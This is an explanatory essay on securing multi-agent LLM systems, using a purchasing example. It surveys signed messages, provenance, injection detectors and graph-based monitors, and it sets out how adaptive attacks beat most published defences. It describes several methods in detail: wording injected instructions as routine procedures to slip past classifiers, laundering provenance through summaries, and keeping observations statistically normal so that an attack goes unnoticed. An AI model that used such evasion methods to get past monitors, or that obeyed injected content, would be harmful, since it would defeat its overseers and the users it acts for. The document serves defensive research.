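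Take three generals, one of them a traitor, and messages without signatures. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him, "The commander told me to retreat." Two explanations fit:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is a traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is reporting truthfully.

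If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. He receives the same messages when the commander is a traitor, so he has to attack then too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats, which violates the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind and refer them to a rigorous proof elsewhere.

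The impossibility extends to larger groups. If a method let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of *m* generals, but no method works for three generals and one traitor. So agreement without signatures takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Four are enough for one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, at least two of those versions are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay his orders faithfully, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

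In the signed version of the three-generals problem, the commander signs his order and each lieutenant forwards the signed order to the other. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot forge a "retreat" order with the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1 holds only one valid order and attacks. If the commander is the traitor and signs two different orders, each lieutenant receives both and knows he is a traitor, because only he could have signed them. The lieutenants then both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict, so they do the same thing.

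With up to *m* traitors, the lieutenants sign and forward each new order until *m* lieutenants have signed it. The difficult case is a treacherous commander, who might arrange for an order to reach only some of the loyal lieutenants. Because the commander is one of the traitors, at most *m* − 1 lieutenants can be, so at least one of the *m* who signed is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else. The method therefore works for any number of traitors, although agreement is only meaningful if at least two generals are loyal.

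This is a large gain. For example, if a supplier signs both a $4 quote to the planning agent and a $6 bill to the payment agent, the two agents can compare the messages and prove the contradiction to a third party.

The theorem also has conditions that a purchasing system may not meet. Messages between honest participants have to arrive, and the receiver has to notice when one is missing. If every path from the supplier to the payment agent runs through a hijacked agent, that agent can still withhold a signed quote, even though it cannot alter it. Signatures also do not stop a dishonest majority from winning a vote. Lamport's note on the earlier paper *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, says that 2*m* + 1 participants are enough with signatures, where *m* is the number of traitors. That number makes sense when the agents decide by majority, because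 the honest ones then have to outnumber the rest. If AI agents all run on the same model, a text that fools one may well fool the others, so the number of traitors can jump from none to all of them at once.

The generals' method makes them agree, but they can still be wrong. If the supplier signs a false load test and sends the same certificate to every agent, they will all agree on it and the method will have worked as designed. Lamport and colleagues note that when computers read a faulty sensor, the method can guarantee only that all of them use the same input. For important inputs, they recommend several sensors, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

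### A test on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured what signing adds in a system of six language-model agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator assigned work to agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents processed but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy tried 14 attack routes with 50 attacks each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the worst result of the three.

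They then added four defences. Every message between agents carried a signature and a provenance record of the agents that had contributed to it. A filter at each agent's boundary checked for instructions and malformed data. Each agent could use only the tools its role required. A detector monitored communication for unusual patterns. The table gives the attack success rate for each route.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
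|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With the detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing and provenance cut injection between agents by 91% but, as expected, had no effect on attacks through user input and tool outputs. An agent can read a manipulated web page that has no signature, and because the agent itself is genuine, its messages still pass the check. Signing added only about 3 milliseconds per message. With all four defences in place, a task that normally took 4.8 seconds took 4.7% longer.

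Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after. Averaging the last row over the 14 routes gives 3.2% rather than 4.2%. They do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall finding.

The 91% is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy attribute it to the fact that an attacker cannot forge a signature by injecting instructions, which fits attacks that imitate a trusted message. But in one of the four routes between agents, a compromised agent puts the instruction into its own reply, and software that signs all outgoing messages would sign that one too. In another, an agent sends so much text that the receiver loses track of its original instructions. This attack succeeded 28% of the time, and Paul and Nandy do not list it among those that signing prevents. If its success rate had stayed at 28%, the average for the four routes would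 have been at least 7%, even if the other three attacks had never succeeded. The reported average is 2.8%, so something besides the signatures, perhaps the provenance records, must have contributed, but the test combined the two.

Paul and Nandy revised their attacks until they got past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then tested all four defences with that fixed set, without revising any attack to get past the filter or the detector. They warn that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. The results also come from one system built by two researchers, on models that were about two years old at publication. The results are decent evidence that signing closes the channel between agents to outsiders, but weak evidence for any particular residual rate.

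### When the genuine sender lies

The most basic objection to origin checks is that an authentic message can be false. The supplier's signature proves that its key signed the words "passed the load test", but not that the brackets passed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust*, which proposes that agents sign a statement of what they are about to do, acknowledges that a signature guarantees attribution but not wisdom.

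Attribution is still useful because a supplier that has signed a false certificate cannot plausibly deny it later, and the manufacturer has evidence for a court or for a rating that other buyers will see. This gives a firm with a reputation to lose a reason not to lie, but it does little to deter a company newly set up for a single sale.

Adding independent sources to signatures can make a lie harder to sustain. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* recommends both signed data and diverse input channels that software can check against one another. The manufacturer could require the testing laboratory to sign the load test, so that a dishonest supplier would have to corrupt the laboratory or steal its key to falsify the result. Two comparison sites that copy the supplier's data sheet add no independent evidence, even if both sign their pages.

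### When an honest sender signs what it was tricked into saying

An honest signer can also unknowingly sign a harmful message. The best-known case, which predates AI agents, is the SolarWinds hack. In 2020, Russian hackers got into the process SolarWinds used to package its software and added malicious code. Schneier on Security reports that the code went out to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and that the hack went undetected for 14 months. Checking the publisher's identity more carefully would not have helped the customers, because the software did come from SolarWinds.

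Agents make this problem worse because anyone who can get text in front of them can try to influence what they sign. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes signed requests and signed logs for agents from different organisations, acknowledges that its identity checks do not directly prevent prompt injection. Prompt injection works through the content an agent processes, while the agent's identity remains valid.

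A common remedy is to require a second signature. The AAM/5C design recommends this to guard against an insider who signs a malicious policy with a legitimate key, because the software that enforces policies cannot distinguish such a policy from a proper one. The manufacturer could likewise require two signatures for the first payment to any new account. A second signature helps only if the two signers would fail for different reasons. If the planning agent and a checking agent both look up the account in the same poisoned memory, both will sign. A clerk who calls the supplier on a known number is a better second signer but takes longer.

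### Stolen keys and multiplied identities

An attacker who steals the supplier's private key can sign as the supplier, and every check will pass. Designers therefore try to limit the secrets that can be stolen. In *aiAuthZ*, agents refer to secrets by name, and a separate broker grants access only after authorising the request, so a compromised agent's machine holds no long-lived credentials. This limits how long stolen credentials are useful, but an attacker who controls the agent may not need the key. The attacker can ask the broker to act on the agent's behalf, and preventing misuse then depends on the rules about what the agent may do.

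Once a theft is discovered, the owner revokes the key, and honest receivers should reject it after they learn of the revocation. ATI has no central authority, because its member organisations vouch for one another directly, and it lists distributing revocations consistently among its operational challenges. *Trust Without Trusting* rejects a request when the receiver cannot reach the revocation list. This is the safer choice for a payment, but it lets anyone who can block access to the list stop purchasing.

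Revoking a stolen key blocks later messages signed with it but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. If the planning agent stored a false price in the shared memory while the key was still valid, the price stays there after the key is revoked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, notes that the harm also depends on what remains in the system after the source is removed. To remove the false data, the manufacturer needs provenance records that show which entries came from messages signed with the stolen key and which other entries depend on those.

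An attacker who cannot steal an identity can create new ones. Anyone can generate a thousand key pairs in a moment, and a thousand validly signed quotes of $6 would make $6 look like the market price. Many defences assume that attackers will not do this. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026), for instance, describes a way to protect the records of past work that agents share, but it assumes that attackers corrupt only a minority of agents. That assumption can fail if anyone can join freely, because one person can then create enough agents to form a majority.

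The remedy is to make identities harder to obtain or to count something other than keys. In ATI, each organisation vouches for its own agents, so the manufacturer could count companies and treat fifty agents from one supplier as one source. An attacker could still register shell companies, but this takes money and leaves paperwork, which deters casual attackers more than serious ones. Real companies can also collude, and ATI acknowledges that collusion among authorised agents can look like legitimate cooperation and is hard to prevent with fixed access rules alone.

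### What summaries lose

A signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed. When the research agent condenses ten supplier pages into a paragraph, none of the original signatures matches the result, and the agent signs the paragraph as its own. The planning agent can then verify that the research agent, which it trusts, wrote the summary, but can no longer verify where any sentence in it came from.

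*CoSec* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on communities of agents, includes "provenance laundering", in which content moves from document to document until the restriction on it is no longer apparent. It also includes forging a source marker or an approval. A signature on the marker would stop the forgery but not the laundering, because each agent in the chain can honestly sign what it passes on.

Trust labels like those in FIDES are one answer, if ordinary software carries them from agent to agent rather than relying on a language model to preserve them. Paul and Nandy's provenance records list the agents that contributed to a message, but to help here they would also need to list the pages those agents read. Otherwise they trace a message back only to the research agent, and not to the attacker's page. Labels also become less useful with every step, because nearly everything in a purchasing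 system soon depends partly on some supplier's text.

The other solution is to check the original record. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this with a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, and the worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the original record. When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 cases. When the worker had been misled, the aggregators could be misled too, and a signature on the worker's report would not have prevented this. Giving the aggregators the original record reduced their errors to zero, even though the workers were as corrupted as before.

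In a test with real agent software, the attack led to a wrong answer in 15 of 40 cases. This fell to 3 of 40 with a verifier that made the worker quote the original record, and to 1 of 40 with a verifier told only that the data store might be unreliable. With so few cases, the two results are statistically indistinguishable, so it is unclear whether the quotation or the suspicion reduced the errors. The two verifiers could still differ a good deal in practice, because one that distrusts everything may also reject sound reports, and error rates under attack do not show how often that happens.

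Quoting the source helps when the falsehood was introduced after the information left it. The manufacturer could keep each supplier's signed quote with the summary and have the payment agent's software read the account number from the original, but this does not help if the supplier's quote was itself false.

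## How detectors work and how they fare against attackers who adapt

A supplier can sign a false quote, and an honest agent can sign a summary of it. To catch either, the manufacturer needs a detector, which could examine the wording of a message, the pattern of messages between agents, whether other sources confirm a claim, or whether an agent's next action fits its task. Researchers have built detectors of all four kinds. Many score well on known attacks and much worse once attackers adapt.

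### Reading one message at a time

The most common detector is a classifier that reads each text before the agent does. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all built the same way, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Developers take a small language model of a type called BERT and train it on harmless texts and known attacks. The model scores each new text by how closely it resembles the attacks, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts.

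Such a classifier recognises wording, so an attacker can evade it by phrasing an instruction as a routine office procedure. Many of the texts that got past these classifiers were not obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues think the classifiers could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms. A request to email a list to a coordinator may be ordinary in one company and an attack in another. Similarly, a quote of $3.80 for brackets that don't exist contains no suspicious wording.

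Defenders can update a detector after seeing what got past it. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which LLM agents write detection rules from samples of new attacks. In a test on the agent software OpenClaw, an attacker who could read the rules tried to rewrite 113 blocked attacks to get past them. Fifty contained a fixed string that the rules matched, so rewriting could not help. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got through within five attempts each, which raised the miss rate across all 113 from zero to 34%.

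CAITLYN then generated new rules from those 38 texts and caught all of them, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. This is a weak test of the update because it used only the texts the new rules came from and did not let the attacker adapt to those rules.

### Watching who tells whom what

With several agents, a defender can compare them with one another, as the communication monitor in Paul and Nandy's test did. The best-known detector of this kind is G-Safeguard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *G-Safeguard*. It treats the system as a graph in which each agent is a node and each channel between two agents is an edge. After every round of conversation, it does the following:

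1. An embedding model turns each agent's messages into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The messages on each channel get a vector too.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it. After several updates, the vector reflects both what the agent wrote and what it heard.
3. A scoring function converts the vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
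4. Software cuts the outgoing channels of agents with a high probability.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. They measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds. When attackers used manipulated tools against a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, G-Safeguard reduced this share from 36.5% to 3.0%. In a larger system of 65 agents, it reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts tested. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

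G-Safeguard has some independent support. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt it for a recommender system and found that it reduced the contamination of user agents in every setting tested.

A detector trained on labelled attacks may not recognise a new kind of attack. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on agents with false memories. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random compromised agent above a random honest one, was between 60% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored between 94% and 96% on the same task in their main tests, where it learned from labelled examples of attacks.

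Their own detector, BlindGuard, learns only from normal conversations. It describes each agent by three vectors: its own, a combination of its neighbours', and the average over the whole system. To create examples of abnormal agents, Miao and colleagues add random noise to the vectors of normal ones. They then train a network to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. In use, agent *i* gets the anomaly score

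*s*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

where *N* is the number of agents, *z*ᵢ is the network's vector for agent *i*, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The agent least like the rest gets the highest score. On the false memories, BlindGuard's AUC was between 73% and 79%.

But the agent that stands out may not be the one lying. An honest specialist might stand out, while a supplier's agent that overstates its stock in the same tone as the other agents may be hard to notice.

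The tests also gave BlindGuard the number of compromised agents, which a real defender would not know. Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents each time and had the detector flag the three with the highest scores. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which presents a successor, does the same. Under this rule, a detector would flag three honest agents even if nobody were attacking the system.

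*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests both detectors against stealthier attacks, which imitate the format and style of harmless requests. The paper's own detector, AcMAS, uses activations rather than messages. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer. AcMAS averages the activations from normal runs and flags an agent whose activations point too far away from that average. The table gives the results for injected misinformation in a set of common-sense questions. The agents either took turns in fixed rounds or worked asynchronously, each starting when its task was ready.

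| Detector | Missed, fixed rounds | False alarms, fixed rounds | Missed, asynchronous | False alarms, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 18% | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| BlindGuard | 37% | 30% | 58% | 52% |
| AcMAS | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% |

Agents in a purchasing system would normally work asynchronously, because suppliers reply on their own schedules. When agents worked asynchronously, G-Safeguard did little better than chance, and BlindGuard flagged a larger share of the honest agents than of the compromised ones. Both detectors' results varied enormously from run to run, so the exact figures matter less than the drop in performance.

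The figures for AcMAS come from its developers, who did not test it against an adaptive attacker. Xu and colleagues call attacks that shift activations gradually an open challenge, but they expect such attacks to be hard because each small step must also escape detection. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its baseline using agents it has classified as normal, so a patient attacker might be able to shift that baseline. AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, so the manufacturer could run it on its own open models but not on the supplier's agent.

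Graph detectors also have difficulty distinguishing attackers from honest agents that relay poisoned content. In an example from *PropGuard* (2026), three attackers misled five honest agents. By the third round, the honest agents' risk scores had risen from zero to between 0.62 and 0.93, close to the attackers' scores of 1. PropGuard therefore traces suspicious messages back to the earliest one. *INFA-Guard* (2026) trains its network to tell attackers from the agents they have infected. If the manufacturer shut down its research agent for repeating a poisoned web page, other agents could still read the page.

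### Asking another agent or another source

A detector can also check a claim against information from another source. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes two ways to do this with agents. Challenger instructs agents to question and verify what the others tell them, and Inspector adds a reviewing agent that corrects messages before they reach their recipient. The checker compares the claim with whatever evidence it has, then approves or objects.

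Such a check can catch a lie even when its wording seems normal. For example, if the supplier's agent claims to have 10,000 brackets in stock, a visit to the warehouse can show whether that is true. In the chain of agents described earlier, a verifier that made a misled worker quote the original record reduced wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. That test covered only cases under attack, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

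The value of a second opinion depends on where it comes from. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) planted misinformation in agent teams by hijacking an agent, poisoning the documents an agent looks up, and corrupting a tool's output. Another agent with its own information could expose a hijacked agent, but one that consults the same poisoned documents will find the same falsehood and confirm it. The agents in AI Village that took an empty file as proof that a contact list existed were all relying on the same file.

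Suppose a checking agent approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If three such agents check independently and all approve, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5³, or about 91. But if the three agents run on the same model and read the same page, the second and third will tend to approve whatever the first did. If they always agree, the odds rise only by a factor of 4.5, and a planning agent that counts the three approvals as independent evidence will be far too confident.

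Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the probability that one checker approves a false claim, and suppose the checkers all give the same answer in a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest. A false claim then gets past all *k* checkers with probability

*c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *p*ᵏ.

If three independent checkers each miss 20% of false claims (*p* = 20%), 0.8% of false claims get past all three. If the checkers all succeed or all fail together in half of all cases, 10.4% get through, and even a hundred checkers would not bring this below 10%. However, independence also increases false alarms. If a single objection raises an alarm, three independent checkers that each reject 10% of true claims will raise false alarms on 27% of them.

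These figures are averages over many claims, so they understate the risk that shared weaknesses pose when an attacker adapts. An attacker who can test texts on the same model will pick one that fools it, and every copy of the model is then likely to approve that text.

Using models from different companies should help, though it's unclear how much. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret entrusted to them. Although all three were vulnerable, a text that fools one model may still fail on another. Checking a different source of facts, such as the warehouse, is safer than having a different model read the same web page.

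### Checking whether an action fits the task

The remaining kind of detector checks whether the user's request calls for the action the agent is about to take. If not, it blocks the action or raises an alarm.

One such detector, MELON, makes this judgement by running the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from text in the tools' output, since the second run didn't include the user's request. A payment the agent made because of instructions on a web page would therefore appear in both runs, but a payment to a dishonest supplier at a false price would appear only in the first, as an honest purchase would.

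Attackers can defeat MELON's comparison with text that misleads the agent only during the real task. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that existing defences judge individual pieces of text and do not enforce the user's task. In its tests, MELON, PIGuard and a model trained to resist injections all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The adaptive test used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, so the rate over all cases is probably lower.

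*AgentShield* (2026) offers the strongest evidence that detectors can withstand attackers who adapt. It gives the agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires, so a call to one of them suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. The test comprised 1,728 runs, with 48 attacks tried three times each on four models in three languages. Some attackers knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew the whole defence. On the commercial models, the defence detected every successful attack. Agents often called a fake tool even when the attack warned them that it was a trap.

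This perfect record is based on only the 43 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-5-mini refused every attack. Catching all 43 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, or more, since many of the runs repeated the same attack. A decoy also doesn't catch an attacker who changes only a price or an account number, because the agent then uses its ordinary tools instead of the decoy.

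### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest test of adaptive attacks. They chose twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks, and Data Sentinel's had reported almost no missed attacks.

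Six of the twelve defences are preventive, since they try to make the model follow its instructions, and the other six are detectors. RPO and Circuit Breakers deal mainly with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers, so they are less relevant to manipulated information.

The attacking program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to propose a better text. For most defences, an LLM rewrote the text, with up to 800 tries per case. When the defence was a classifier, the attacker also received the classifier's score.

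For the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, the table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. "Fixed attack" is their own measurement with one standard attack text. The last column is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. A dash means the figure does not apply or they did not report a comparable one.

| Defence | Type | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
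|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prevention | Marks the text to be trusted | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prevention | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| RPO | Prevention | Adds a protective prompt | – | 98% | – |
| Circuit Breakers | Prevention | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% | – |
| StruQ | Prevention | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% | – |
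| MetaSecAlign | Prevention | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detection | Classifies text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detection | Classifies text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Detection | Classifies text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detection | Classifies text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Data Sentinel | Detection | Tests whether a text disrupts a dummy task | – | Every case | – |
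| MELON | Detection | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard held up best, but it roughly halved the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, presumably because it blocked so much harmless text. PromptGuard barely affected the agent's work on harmless tasks, but it stopped almost no attacks. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why tests with fixed attacks are misleading. The standard attack text never worked on this model, even with no defence, so any defence would have scored a perfect 0%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Some defences therefore did help this model, but far less than a score of 0% suggests.

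The attackers in these tests may have had advantages that real attackers lack. A dishonest supplier doesn't normally see the score that the manufacturer's detector gives its messages, and may not get 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the system and has plenty of computing power. That assumption is realistic for a detector anyone can download, because the attacker can practise on their own copy.

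They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether there was a defence. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

However, individual human attempts usually failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. These failures matter if they have consequences for the attacker. Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search typically needed 46 tries to succeed. An attacker who made those tries on the manufacturer's live system would probably set off several alarms first, and the manufacturer could stop dealing with that supplier. A success rate that counts only the best of many tries does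 not capture this benefit of detection. But an attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of the system may succeed on the first live attempt.

The successful attacks in AgentDojo left a trace, since the agent sent an email or changed a file without its user asking it to. The classifiers missed the attacks because they judged the text before the agent acted on it. These results are therefore stronger evidence against those particular detectors than against the premise that harmful manipulation leaves a trace.

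### Fixed rules under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or other designs that fix the plan in advance, because the attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a more flexible preventive design called Progent. It uses ordinary software to check every tool call against a list of the calls and arguments permitted for the task, whereas MELON tries to work out where an action came from. An LLM writes Progent's list and may extend it after reading what the tools return. The researchers therefore designed their adaptive attack to persuade this LLM to permit a harmful call.

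On AgentDojo, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and in 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to the model.

Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against MELON from 0% to 89% but did not raise it against Progent. This difference favours Progent's fixed rules, but the two tests were very unequal. Nasr and colleagues searched through hundreds of texts per case to attack MELON, while Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a single template written by hand. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their template did worse than the standard attack because its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They work for a security company that builds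 tools of this kind, although they state that a stronger attack might succeed.

The six failed preventive defences show that a defence does not protect a system just because it is preventive. All six rely on a language model to resist the attacker's text, and most of the failed detectors rely on a trained model to recognise it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks and also found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary code that checked each answer for secrets before the user saw it, which let none through in 15,000 attacks.

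That filter is a detector too, and it worked because the defenders knew in advance exactly what to look for. The manufacturer can write a similar check for account numbers, but it has no list of true load tests to compare with a supplier's claim.

Where no exact rule exists, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, such as one that tracks provenance and one that looks for disagreement between models. An attacker would then have to evade all of them with the same text. This recommendation may be consistent with the finding that stacked detectors failed, because detectors of similar design tend to share weaknesses, as do checkers that run on the same model. Such a combination still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows every part of it.

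Newer models are harder to attack, but attackers are using newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an adaptive attacker with 25 tries per case succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6 and the protections Google places around it. Nasr and colleagues had earlier succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically within 13 tries, though they used a different attacking model. In the 2026 paper, stronger attacking models also succeeded more often against the defending models.

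## Attacks that cannot be told from normal behaviour

Most of the attacks that got past detectors in adaptive tests still made an agent do something its user had not asked for, so a better detector might have caught them. But manipulation strong enough to matter does not always leave such a trace, contrary to the second premise of the argument for detection. An attacker who controls everything a defender observes can sometimes cause heavy losses while keeping those observations statistically indistinguishable from normal ones. Whether a real attacker ever has that much control depends largely on how the defender builds the system.

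### Detection as a choice between two distributions

A detector receives an observation *x*, such as a day's quotes, orders and payments, and has to decide whether it came from normal behaviour or an attack. Let P(*x*) be the probability of *x* when nobody is attacking, and Q(*x*) its probability under a particular attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theorem by Neyman and Pearson, which shows that raising an alarm when the ratio P(*x*)/Q(*x*) falls below a threshold misses the fewest attacks of any test with the same false alarm rate.

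How good the best test is depends on how much P and Q differ. A common measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(*x*) · ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability without the attack and its probability with it, where the average is taken over what the defender observes when there is no attack. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Otherwise it is positive.

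If the divergence is zero, the observations contain no information about whether an attack is under way. A detector that flags 5% of normal days will also flag 5% of attacked days and miss the other 95%. Its false alarm rate and miss rate sum to 1, as with random guessing. This holds for every test, so a more capable model would not improve the detector.

An attacker may also settle for a small divergence. Suppose each episode, such as a day of purchasing, has a divergence of *e*, and the episodes are independent. Their divergences then add up to *ne* after *n* episodes, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that, for any test,

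false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(*ne*/2).

A divergence of 0.001 is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52.2% of the time. At that level, the two error rates sum to at least 0.9 after 20 episodes and at least 0.5 after 500. After 2,000 episodes the bound reaches zero, so it no longer rules out a perfect detector, but it does not show that a good one exists.

A patient defender who knows both distributions will eventually detect any attack that keeps repeating with the same positive divergence, but if the divergence is small, the attacker may have taken a large sum by then. Suppose 1% of the manufacturer's orders involve a genuine change of bank account, and an attacker adds one false but genuine-looking change per thousand orders. The rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, a divergence of about 0.00005 per order. After 10,000 orders, the false-alarm and miss rates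 of any detector that only looks at how often accounts change still sum to at least 0.51. By then the attacker has received about ten payments, or $400,000 at $40,000 each.

### An attack that leaves the frequencies unchanged

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate an undetectable attack with a one-step game. The game starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses one of two actions. The average returns stated in the paper are consistent with a payoff of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action. For the manufacturer, the state might be whether a batch of brackets is high-strength or standard, and the action might be which customer to send it to.

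Without an attack, the victim always chooses correctly and earns 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1 on average. An attacker who controls what the victim observes can show it the wrong state every time, so that the victim earns nothing. But the victim then observes the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence is large, at 1/3 · ln(1/2) + 2/3 · ln 2, or about 0.23. If the victim plays 20 rounds and raises an alarm when it observes the first state more than ten times, its false alarm rate is 3.8% and its miss rate is 9.2%.

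To stay hidden, the attacker lies every time the game starts in the first state but only half the time when it starts in the second. The victim then observes the first state with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the second with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3. These are the normal frequencies, so the divergence is zero. The victim chooses correctly only when the attacker tells the truth, and earns 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6.

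| | Victim observes first state | Victim observes second state | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Detectable attack | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Undetectable attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

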